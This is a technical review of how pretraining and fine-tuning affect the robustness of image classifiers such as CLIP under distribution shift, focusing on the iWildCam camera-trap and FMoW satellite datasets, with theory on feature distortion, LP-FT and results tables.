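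This result makes it unlikely that ImageNet pretraining helped at new cameras because the network had already learned what animals look like. If that were the reason, pretraining on photographs of furniture and vehicles should have helped much less. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently varied set of classes trains a network to ignore things like lighting and position, which is compatible with the conjecture about viewpoints.

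With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using a quarter as many classes with four times as many images in each made no difference. The same was true with 300,000 images. The researchers also varied the range of images within each class. They built 16 broad classes, such as "bird" or "furniture", and filled each one from 4, 8 or 12 of ImageNet's narrower classes while keeping the number of images constant. The lines were again nearly the same. The researchers note that this can't hold in the extreme, since a dataset that repeats one image would be useless.

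Pretraining on iNaturalist and ImageNet gave similar lines, both with the full datasets and with 150,000 images from each, although iNaturalist is closer in content to iWildCam. FractalDB-1k, which contains 1,000 classes of computer-generated fractals, was much less effective but still better than no pretraining. Natural-looking images gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractal images.

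The researchers used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts, to produce 150,000 images of ImageNet's classes. Pretraining on these images worked as well as pretraining on 150,000 real photographs. With 1.2 million generated images, the line was slightly lower than with real ones. The researchers think this may be because the generated objects tend to be centred and uncluttered, so additional images add less variety. In camera-trap photographs, by contrast, the animal is often half hidden at the edge of the frame.

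The researchers conclude that the number of images matters most, followed by the detail of the labels. This conclusion applies to the range they tested, which ends at about 1.3 million images for supervised pretraining. Even within that range, there are signs that adding images stops helping, since the full iNaturalist set has less than half as many images as ImageNet and gives about the same line.

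All of these conclusions also depend on iWildCam. Ramanujan and colleagues repeated some of the tests on DomainNet, training on one visual style and testing on another. For most pairs of styles, models pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. The exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, merging ImageNet's classes into 232 removed nearly all of the advantage over training from scratch, whereas on iWildCam it had barely mattered. The detail needed in the pretraining labels therefore seems to vary from one shift to another.

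### Fine-tuned CLIP and the ImageNet line

Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned three of OpenAI's CLIP models on iWildCam, all with vision transformer encoders pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. They also fine-tuned two smaller CLIP models with ResNet-50 encoders, each pretrained on 15 million pairs, one from YFCC and the other from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. All five models fell on the line for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

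OpenAI's CLIP models were pretrained on roughly 300 times as many images as the ImageNet networks, with captions instead of class labels. If neither difference puts fine-tuned CLIP above the line, its advantage at new cameras is about what its higher ID score predicts. Larger pretraining would then move a model along the line but not above it. The 12-point gap would be normal for a pretrained model with that ID score and would need no explanation specific to CLIP.

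This evidence is thinner than the rest of the paper's, and Ramanujan and colleagues call it preliminary. Five models are too few to fit a reliable line of their own. The comparison with the ImageNet networks is also only a correlation, because the CLIP models differ from them in data, training loss and, in three cases, architecture. Two of these differences could cancel each other out. The two ResNet-50 models are a cleaner comparison, since they share an encoder and the number of pretraining pairs but use different data sources. Their scores differ, but both lie on the line.

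Scores from other papers fit this pattern less well. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in the table above has almost the same ID score as Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50 (47.2 and 47.0), but its OOD score is 4.6 points higher. This comparison doesn't use a fitted line, so the choice of slope can't explain the difference. If the ResNet-50 is typical of models pretrained on ImageNet, this CLIP model is more robust than expected from its ID score.

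Several explanations could reconcile the two findings. The ResNet-50 may lie somewhat below the ImageNet line, since individual models scatter around it. The two papers also trained and selected their models differently. Rare species make macro F1 uncertain by a few points, although some of that uncertainty cancels out when both models classify the same photographs. CLIP may also have an advantage of a few points, which is too small to detect with five models on a scatter plot. The scores rule out a large advantage more convincingly than a small one. To settle the question, researchers would need to fine-tune dozens of CLIP and ImageNet models with the same settings and compare the two fitted lines.

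Shi and colleagues also found fine-tuned CLIP near the baseline trend on ImageNet. They pretrained CLIP models on YFCC or LAION, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them on four shifted test sets. When they controlled only for ImageNet accuracy, average effective robustness was −1.0 points for the YFCC models and −1.3 for the LAION models. Results on individual shifts ranged from about −4 to +3 points, so pretraining may still have affected some of them.

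These comparisons include no comparable set of fully fine-tuned CLIP models for FMoW. The closest evidence is that linear probes on CLIP stay close to the FMoW line, as do fine-tuned ImageNet networks. Even models trained from scratch fall on that line, so the case that pretraining only moves models along it is stronger for FMoW than for iWildCam.

### Data as the source of CLIP's robustness

Zero-shot CLIP has high effective robustness on ImageNet. Accuracy falls by about 12 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 for most ImageNet models, but by only about 6 for CLIP. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

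To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers traced 463,622 labeled ImageNet training images back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on the images and captions, and trained the same encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their class labels. The CLIP models roughly followed the same trend as ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions did not in itself make them more robust.

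In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained an encoder on the 15 million images of YFCC without their captions. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier, with labels found by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This simple method came close to the accuracy of CLIP trained on the same data. They conclude that more varied training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that captions help only indirectly, by removing the need to label such images by hand.

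These controlled experiments appear to contradict the result that fine-tuned CLIP lies on the ImageNet line for iWildCam, but the two papers test models at different stages. Fang and colleagues compare models whose main training data differ, such as ImageNet and web images. In the iWildCam experiments, every model finishes by training on the same wildlife photographs. If training data largely determine a model's robustness, fine-tuning different models on the same data should make them more similar in robustness. Some difference remains, since models trained from scratch on iWildCam lie on a lower line.

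Findings on dataset size also appear to conflict. Fang and colleagues rule out the number of training images as a cause of CLIP's robustness, because earlier studies found that training on random subsets changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues name the number of pretraining images as the most important factor. Their iWildCam experiments shrank only the pretraining data, whereas the earlier studies shrank the data for the task itself. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION image-text pairs and tested them zero-shot on ImageNet and its variants. In those tests, as in the earlier studies, size made little difference to the trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the variants.

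More data also doesn't guarantee robustness. In Taori and colleagues' large comparison of ImageNet models, most of the accurate models with clearly positive effective robustness had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set, but some models with extra data showed no such gain.

### The choice of reference set

Shi and colleagues question whether zero-shot CLIP has this extra robustness at all, because a low score on an unfamiliar ID set inflates the measure. They correct for this by predicting OOD accuracy from two ID scores, one for each source of training data:

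$$
\text{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b .
$$

Here $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet, $y$ is accuracy on a test set made from the web data, and the weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the offset $b$ come from fitting about a hundred models. Some were trained on one source and others on a mixture of both. With two accuracies as inputs, the trend line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's height above it. The table gives the average over four shifted versions of ImageNet.

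| Zero-shot CLIP models | Effective robustness, ImageNet accuracy only | Effective robustness, both ID scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Trained on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Downloaded models trained on LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |

The plane also predicts the scores much better. In the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models, $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rises from 0.216 to 0.982. The downloaded models in the last row are a good test of the plane because Shi and colleagues did not use them to fit it.

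Both papers attribute CLIP's unusual position on the ImageNet plots to its training data, but they differ on whether to call it robustness. For someone choosing between CLIP and another model with the same ImageNet accuracy to use on sketches, CLIP's advantage is real and useful. But the advantage doesn't establish that CLIP has learned to cope with unfamiliar data, since sketches may just have been more familiar to it.

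On iWildCam, the same mismatch may explain part of zero-shot CLIP's +8.2 points in the worked example. Comparing fine-tuned CLIP with fine-tuned ImageNet networks is fairer because both have trained on the ID cameras, though their pretraining data still differ.

A correction with two ID scores would be hard to apply to OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues say their method requires full knowledge of the training data, which OpenAI has not released. The method also assumes that the two ID sets resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD set. This is probably not true of web photographs and camera-trap pictures, since pictures from two wildlife cameras have more in common with each other than with a typical web photograph.

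As an extreme example, *Accuracy on the Line* describes replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses, which raises effective robustness but makes the model worse. The standard FMoW baseline has an average accuracy of 59.7% ID and 53.0% OOD. If it guessed at random on half of all images, its accuracy would fall to about 30.7% ID and 27.3% OOD. An illustrative probit line with slope 1 through the original model predicts 25.0% OOD at the lower ID accuracy, so the degraded model would have an effective robustness of about 2 points.

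A milder version of this occurs in ordinary training. On iWildCam, models fine-tuned with some weight decay seem to lie above the line for models fine-tuned with none, but the models with the best ID and OOD scores use no weight decay and would be the better choice for a new camera.

### When the correlation fails

A trend line makes sense as a baseline only if there is a trend, and some datasets have none. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, *Accuracy on the Line* found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

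The correlation between ID and OOD performance can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report this on several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, OOD scores fall as ID scores rise, so choosing the model with the best ID validation score misses the models that do best on shifted data. The researchers add that studies that select models this way can't discover the problem, because they discard the models with lower ID scores and higher OOD scores.

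Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify two conditions that can produce a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy: noise in the data, such as wrong labels, and nuisance features, which are parts of the input unrelated to the correct answer. They prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions. A model can fit wrong labels by relying on nuisance features, and its errors can then grow when those features change.

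iWildCam has both ingredients, in its burst-level labels and its camera backgrounds. The measured correlation is nevertheless positive, so these ingredients are evidently not strong enough to reverse it for the models tested. They may still weaken it. When the researchers behind *Accuracy on the Line* removed test frames that were labelled as animals but in which an automatic detector found no animal with high confidence, $R^2$ rose by one or two percentage points. That is a small change, and it concerns noise in the test labels only, because they left the training labels as they were.

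How researchers draw the ID test set matters more. The first version of iWildCam in WILDS randomly split individual photographs from the training cameras between training and ID testing, so frames from one burst could end up in both. On that version, fine-tuned models all had high ID scores but very different OOD scores, which put them on a nearly vertical line when OOD score was plotted against ID score. The OOD test worked the same way as in the current version. A model can apparently classify near-copies of its training photographs correctly without being any better on photographs from new cameras. The current version still has some near-duplicates, especially empty frames from the same camera at similar times of day.

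The ID score is therefore a good guide for choosing among fine-tuned CLIP models on FMoW, but a less reliable one on iWildCam. On iWildCam, a ten-point difference in ID macro F1 probably predicts which model will do better at new cameras, but a two-point difference may not.

### Extrapolation and bias

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) proposes a rule of thumb that may explain why pretraining raises the line on iWildCam but not on FMoW. Pretraining can help when a model has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't help with failures caused by biases in that data, such as a misleading link between a background and a label.

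The paper illustrates the idea with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights $w$ by

$$
w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_i ,
$$

where $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is its label (0 or 1), $p_i$ is the predicted probability of label 1, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change is always a combination of training inputs. If no training input has any component in some direction, the weights in that direction never move and keep the values that pretraining gave them. When test inputs do vary in that direction, good pretrained values help. But if the background varies in the training data and predicts the label there, training will put weight on the background wherever the weights started.

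New wildlife cameras involve both extrapolation and bias in the training data. Models must extrapolate to unfamiliar vegetation, angles and lighting, and pretraining on ImageNet may help with this. The bias is the link between species and places, which a model can use to reduce its training loss whether it starts from CLIP's weights or random ones. This would explain why pretraining raises the iWildCam line but leaves a large gap, and why pretraining on 400 million web images might not reduce the gap any more than ImageNet does.

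The rule is less informative about FMoW. Classifying later satellite images also looks like extrapolation, yet ImageNet pretraining doesn't raise models above the line. In DomainNet, a model trained on one visual style has to extrapolate to another, but pretraining produced a separate line for only one pair of styles. So the need to extrapolate doesn't seem to be enough for pretraining to help. The pretraining data presumably also have to contain something relevant to the new inputs, and ImageNet contains little information about how African towns look from above.

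*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* concludes that if pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning set may not have to be large or diverse, and that bias is easier to remove from a small set. For camera traps, that could mean choosing a few thousand photographs in which each species appears against many backgrounds and each background appears with several species. But few species appear at each camera, so for many rare species, the existing photographs probably can't provide such a balanced set.

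## Does fine-tuning damage pretrained features? Theory and measurements

The wider ID-OOD gap after full fine-tuning could come from damage to the pretrained features, or from new cues that work only for the training cameras or years. The best-known argument for damage is *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which proves that, under certain conditions, full fine-tuning does worse on shifted data than a linear probe, even if it starts from perfect features.

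### The two-layer linear model

The proof concerns a very simple network that predicts a number instead of a class:

$$
f(x) = v^\top B x .
$$

The input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The matrix $B$ represents the image encoder and turns $x$ into $k$ features, and $v$ is the head. The correct answer is $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$ for some ideal encoder $B_\star$ and ideal head $v_\star$. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained encoder $B_0$ is close to $B_\star$, apart from a possible rotation. They also assume that the training inputs leave more than $k$ directions of the input space uncovered, and that shifted inputs vary in every direction. These assumptions define good features and a large shift precisely.

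Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ the correct outputs. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

$$
\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .
$$

As with logistic regression earlier, each row of this gradient is a linear combination of training inputs, so $Bu$ never changes for a direction $u$ perpendicular to all of them. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in directions that the training data cover and keeps the pretrained features in the rest. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It causes errors because the model applies the same head to changed and unchanged features, but training fits that head only to the changed ones.

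The head's initial weights determine how much fine-tuning changes the encoder. A head that already works well with the pretrained features makes small errors, so the gradient is small and the encoder barely changes. A random head makes large errors, and gradient descent reduces them by changing the head and the encoder together.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose the correct rule is $y = 2.25x_1 + 3x_2$, and the pretrained encoder computes the single feature $h = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. This feature is perfect because $3.75h = y$ for every input. In the training data $x_2$ is always zero, so one training input, $(1, 0)$ with the answer 2.25, is enough for the example.

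1. A linear probe keeps $h$ and solves $0.6v = 2.25$, which gives $v = 3.75$. For the shifted input $(0, 1)$ it predicts $3.75 \times 0.8 = 3$, which is correct.
2. Full fine-tuning starts from an arbitrary head, say $v = 0.6$. It also trains the encoder's weight on $x_1$, called $b$ here, which starts at 0.6. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 0.8 because $x_2$ is zero in training.
3. With $e = vb - 2.25$, the gradient is $2eb$ for $v$ and $2ev$ for $b$. Since $v$ and $b$ start out equal, they always change by the same amount. Training ends when $vb = 2.25$, so both finish at 1.5.
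4. The fine-tuned model gives the right answer for $(1, 0)$, but for $(0, 1)$ it predicts $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$ instead of 3.

The head should have risen to 3.75, but it stopped at 1.5 because the encoder had made up the rest of the difference for $x_1$. This left the difference for $x_2$ uncorrected.

| Pretrained feature | Training | Final head | Output for (1, 0), correct 2.25 | Output for (0, 1), correct 3 |
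|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ | linear probe | 3.75 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ | full fine-tuning | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ | probe, then full fine-tuning | 3.75 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| $0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2$ | linear probe | 3.75 | 2.25 | −3.0 |
| $0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2$ | full fine-tuning | 1.5 | 2.25 | −1.2 |

In the last two rows, the pretrained feature has the wrong sign on $x_2$. The probe relies on it fully and misses by 6, while full fine-tuning misses by 4.2. So the probe's advantage depends on good pretrained features.

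### What the theorem claims

For a network of any size that meets the assumptions, Kumar and colleagues show that the OOD error of full fine-tuning satisfies

$$
\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).
$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is large if shifted inputs vary strongly in every direction, and $\theta$ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the uncovered directions. The correct overall weight vector is $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The term $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$.

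The lower bound on full fine-tuning's OOD error holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the error. The bound is positive even when the pretrained features are perfect, whereas a linear probe then reaches an OOD error of zero. As the features approach perfect, the probe's OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On ID data, full fine-tuning does better than the probe if the pretrained features have any error, because it can correct that error for the training directions and the probe cannot.

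If $\epsilon$ is large, meaning the model's features are poor, the right-hand side becomes negative and the theorem gives no useful bound.

The bound shrinks as $\varphi$ shrinks, so a better starting head should help. LP-FT therefore trains a linear probe first, then fine-tunes the whole model starting from the probe's head. The proof that this helps covers only perfect features, where the probe already makes no errors and the second stage has nothing to change. For imperfect features, the evidence for LP-FT is experimental.

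### LP-FT on satellite and wildlife images

Across ten distribution shifts, Kumar and colleagues measured an average OOD accuracy of 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probes and 68.9% for LP-FT. One of the ten uses FMoW, but with a different split from WILDS. For this shift, Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000 images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe. The backbone was a ResNet-50 that other researchers had pretrained on unlabelled satellite images using the MoCo-TP method.

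| Training (ResNet-50, MoCo-TP) | ID, North America | OOD, Africa and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 49.1 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| LP-FT | 51.8 | 36.8 |

The probe does worse than full fine-tuning on ID data and better on OOD data, as the theory predicts. LP-FT matches the probe on OOD data, but its ID accuracy is 4.7 points lower than full fine-tuning's.

An FMoW result in the paper's appendix fits the theory less well. When Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning reached 40.2% and the probe 37.1%. The theory predicts that the probe stays ahead throughout training, and FMoW was the only dataset where this selection method reversed the order. The 90% confidence interval for fine-tuning was ±3.1 points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

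They also measured how far each image's feature vector moved during training. If fine-tuning distorts the features, the vectors of ID images should move more than those of OOD images, and they did in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW's satellite images, where the average distance was 0.049 for ID images and 0.056 for OOD images. LP-FT cut both distances to roughly a tenth, so a better head did protect the features.

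The most useful comparison for CLIP is in *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which used ViT-B/16 on both WILDS datasets and started ordinary full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head.

| Dataset (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ID, probe | ID, full | ID, LP-FT | OOD, probe | OOD, full | OOD, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and five shifted sets | 79.9 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
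| iWildCam | 44.5 | 48.1 | 49.7 | 31.1 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| FMoW | 48.2 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 30.5 | 39.2 | 40.4 |

The linear probe beats full fine-tuning on OOD data only on ImageNet. It is 3.9 points behind on iWildCam and 8.7 points behind on FMoW. LP-FT raises the OOD score by 5.7 points on ImageNet and 1.2 points on FMoW, but lowers it by 0.3 points on iWildCam. The 95% confidence intervals for the WILDS scores are between ±0.4 and ±1.0 points, so LP-FT has no clear effect on OOD performance on iWildCam or FMoW. It raises the ID score on iWildCam, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores from 13.1 to 15.0 points.

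Experiments with a larger encoder gave consistent results. In *lo-fi*, Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L on both datasets to test a method in which several machines fine-tune separately and average their weights at the end. The method did worse when it started from the zero-shot head, so they switched to LP-FT. The same change helped ordinary fine-tuning much less.

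In their comparison of optimisers, Kumar and colleagues also found that LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on average across five datasets, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a randomly initialised head. On FMoW, one of the five, however, no method they tried beat ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW by more than about a point on OOD data.

### Whether the theory applies to CLIP on these datasets

The theorem assumes a random or zero head, while CLIP fine-tuning usually starts from the zero-shot head. This could make distortion milder, but the zero-shot head is a poor starting point on iWildCam and FMoW. With ViT-B/16, its accuracy on both is far below the 68.3% it reaches on ImageNet. Yet LP-FT helps far more on ImageNet than on these two datasets, the opposite of what we would expect if a poor starting head were the main problem.

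A likely reason is that CLIP's features are not good enough for these tasks to meet the theorem's assumptions. On FMoW, the probe's ID accuracy was 20.3 points below that of full fine-tuning. With the MoCo-TP encoder, which was pretrained on satellite images, the gap was only 7.4 points, and the probe was more accurate than full fine-tuning on OOD data. The two experiments also used different splits and amounts of training data, so feature quality may not be the only cause.

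Kumar and colleagues tested the role of feature quality more directly on Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs. With good pretrained features, the probe was more accurate than full fine-tuning on OOD data (82.2% vs. 77.8%). With an older pretrained model of the same kind, whose ImageNet accuracy was about 10% lower, fine-tuning was more accurate (71% vs. 66%).

The size of the shift may matter for iWildCam. In the same paper, full fine-tuning beat the probe by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, which closely reproduces its ID dataset. New wildlife cameras come from the same pool as the training cameras, so they may introduce fewer directions that the training data doesn't cover than a change from photographs to paintings does. But the theory gives no way to measure in advance whether the features are good enough or the shift is large enough, so it becomes very hard to test if people explain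 every failed prediction by one of these conditions.

The theory compares full fine-tuning with a probe, and both score far above zero-shot CLIP, so the rise in OOD scores after fine-tuning doesn't refute it. A frozen encoder shows nearly the same gap on iWildCam, which is stronger evidence against distortion as an explanation. The ViT-B/32 probe already suggested this, and with ViT-B/16 the probe loses 13.4 points at new cameras while the fully fine-tuned model loses 13.1. The fine-tuned model also scores higher than the probe at new cameras, so fine-tuning improves the features more than it harms them.

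This comparison also resolves an earlier doubt about the weak ViT-B/32 results. With the stronger encoder, the probe achieves 84% of full fine-tuning's OOD gain over zero-shot CLIP on iWildCam, so frozen features are nearly sufficient for new cameras.

Damage is more plausible on FMoW, where the gap between average ID accuracy and worst-region OOD accuracy is 17.7 points for the probe and 29.3 for full fine-tuning. Distortion could contribute to the extra 11.6 points, but so could features that were learned from regions with plenty of data and work less well in Africa. The scores can't separate these possibilities, and the two models' gaps are again much closer in relative terms.

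### Learning from a limited number of cameras

In a different theory, a gap appears even though there are no pretrained features to damage. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) divides the background of a camera-trap photograph into two kinds of information. Habitat, such as savanna or forest, helps identify animals anywhere, since wild African elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemala. Details such as the number of trees in view identify the camera but have no general connection with the species.

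With few cameras, such details can still appear informative. If the only camera in a savanna has two trees in view, a model can recognise the savanna by the two trees. Gao and colleagues analyse this in a linear regression with $D$ training cameras and $p$ background features, where $D < p$. Compared with the best possible model, a model trained in the ordinary way has an expected extra OOD error of at least

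$$
\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right).
$$

Here $\beta$ holds the true weights of the habitat features, $\tau^2$ is the variance of background features between cameras, and $\gamma^2$ is that variance divided by the variance within one camera. The result assumes unlimited photographs from each camera, so the bound falls with more cameras but not with more photographs from the same places. For illustration, with the 505 background features of the paper's simulations, the factor in brackets is 0.52 for iWildCam's 243 training cameras and would be 0.21 for 400.

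In this model, ignoring backgrounds altogether does not remove the extra error, because it also discards information about the habitat. The extra error then equals the expression without the factor in brackets, however many cameras there are. Gao and colleagues instead propose varying the camera-specific details in the training data while keeping the habitat. On iWildCam, they cut animals out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other training cameras. One version used any training camera, and the other used only cameras that had also recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat.

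| Model | Backgrounds in training | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | original | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| Baseline network | any training camera | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Baseline network | cameras with the same species | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | original | 55.6 | 43.5 | 12.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | cameras with the same species | 56.6 | 45.5 | 11.1 |

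For the baseline network, which scores about the same as Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50, pasting animals onto any background raised the OOD score by 4.5 points and the ID score by only 0.6. This is good evidence that models trained the ordinary way rely on camera-specific backgrounds, because the experiment changed the backgrounds but not the animals. Using only backgrounds from the same habitat added another 1.8 points at new cameras, so part of the background is useful there.

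Gao and colleagues found that pasting onto backgrounds from cameras with the same species lifted the model above the usual trend line between ID and OOD scores. General-purpose changes to the training images, such as random distortions, only moved models along the line. This suggests that pasting does more than give the model more varied pictures.

Fine-tuned CLIP gained less: its OOD score rose by 2.0 points (the two scores had standard errors of 0.7 and 0.3), and the gap narrowed by only about a point. CLIP may depend less on camera-specific backgrounds than the baseline network. Pasting also can't remove every such cue, since each cut-out animal keeps the lighting, viewing angle and image quality of its original camera. The experiment suggests that background cues are one cause of CLIP's gap on iWildCam, but about 11 points of the gap remain unexplained.

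Gao and colleagues did not test satellite images, and the evidence on FMoW is less direct. Both theories predict the gain that Koh and colleagues got from training on a mixture of years, because later images would weaken cues that hold only in the early years and also add to the directions in which fine-tuning updates the features. A more informative test would change an image's regional appearance, such as its vegetation or soil colour, but keep the building the same.

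### Measuring change inside the encoder

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports how much CLIP's representation changes in fine-tuning. The measurements use ImageNet's test images, not iWildCam or FMoW. The first measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models by how they arrange the same set of images. Let each row of $X$ be one image's vector from the first model and each row of $Y$ the same image's vector from the second, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

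$$
\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},
$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

The other measure uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each image vector from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. For ViT-B/16 the dictionary has 2,048 features, of which 16 are active for each image. The researchers trained the autoencoder on zero-shot CLIP's vectors and applied it unchanged to the other models. Feature overlap is the average share of an image's active features that stay the same.

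The table also gives the share of variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct and the average accuracy on four of the five shifted versions of ImageNet, excluding ObjectNet.

| Model (ViT-B/16) | CKA with zero-shot | Feature overlap | Variance not rebuilt | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 100% | 0.22 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% | 1.28 | 59.1 |
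| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 43% | 0.65 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed vectors | 1.00 | 67% | 0.23 | 64.5 |

Full fine-tuning keeps about 3 of an image's 16 features, and weight averaging keeps about 7. The paper interprets the low overlap as the loss of roughly 80% of the model's concepts. But neither feature overlap nor CKA distinguishes lost information from information in a new form. If a representation has six uncorrelated features with equal variance, and training multiplies one of them by ten, CKA falls to 0.43. Yet dividing that feature by ten would restore the original exactly, so a linear classifier could still make the same predictions.

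Feature overlap has a related weakness. A value above 1 in the fourth column means that the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors worse than always predicting the average vector would. The autoencoder then no longer describes the fine-tuned model's vectors, so the features it marks as active may not reliably show what those vectors contain. Overlap could also be low if training had only rotated the representation, which would leave CKA at 1.

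A classification test suggests less forgetting. The same paper lists results for ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on ImageNet and then tested on four other datasets, using CLIP's original text vectors as the classifier. Average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.1%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 68.2% to 63.6%. Fine-tuning did some harm, but a model that had lost four-fifths of its concepts would presumably have done much worse. Part of the drop may come from image vectors that no longer line up with the original text vectors.

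*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* cites work by Mukhoti and colleagues on a similar effect, in which supervised fine-tuning weakens pretrained features that the new task doesn't need. It also describes CAR-FT, a training method meant to preserve the encoder's information about an image's context. Forgetting how darkness or fog changes an animal's appearance could do a wildlife classifier a lot of harm at a new camera, while forgetting how to recognise cars would do little. Neither CKA nor feature overlap on ImageNet can show which kind of forgetting happens on iWildCam.

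### Whether the change causes the loss of robustness

If a model's features change as its robustness falls, the change does not necessarily cause the fall. Longer training or a higher learning rate could change the features and also fit the model more closely to the backgrounds in the training images, and that closer fit could be the reason the OOD score drops.

The ImageNet figures in the table don't suggest a simple relationship between representation change and accuracy either. Full fine-tuning changes the representation drastically, but its accuracy under shift is only 0.4 points below zero-shot CLIP's. Weight averaging and the penalty give almost the same accuracy, although their CKA and feature overlap differ considerably. The accuracy figures for full fine-tuning and weight averaging come from other papers, so they and the representation measurements may come from different models.

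Interventions are more informative. The penalty in the last row adds the squared distance between an image's current vector and its zero-shot vector to the training loss. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under shift by 5.4 points over the published result for full fine-tuning. Limiting how far the vectors move therefore helps on ImageNet, though the penalty may work partly by stopping the encoder from learning new misleading cues.

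| ViT-B/16 | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| With a penalty on changed vectors | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

On iWildCam, the penalty lowered the OOD score by 0.9 points and widened the gap, the opposite of what we would expect if changed features were the main problem. On FMoW, it raised the OOD score by 2.6 points, but a gap of 26.4 points remained. Goyal and colleagues tried a similar penalty on changes to the weights, which raised the OOD score over their own full fine-tuning by 3.1 points on ImageNet, 0.3 on iWildCam and 0.2 on FMoW. Damage to pretrained features therefore seems to be a substantial problem on ImageNet, perhaps a small one on FMoW, and at most a minor one on iWildCam.

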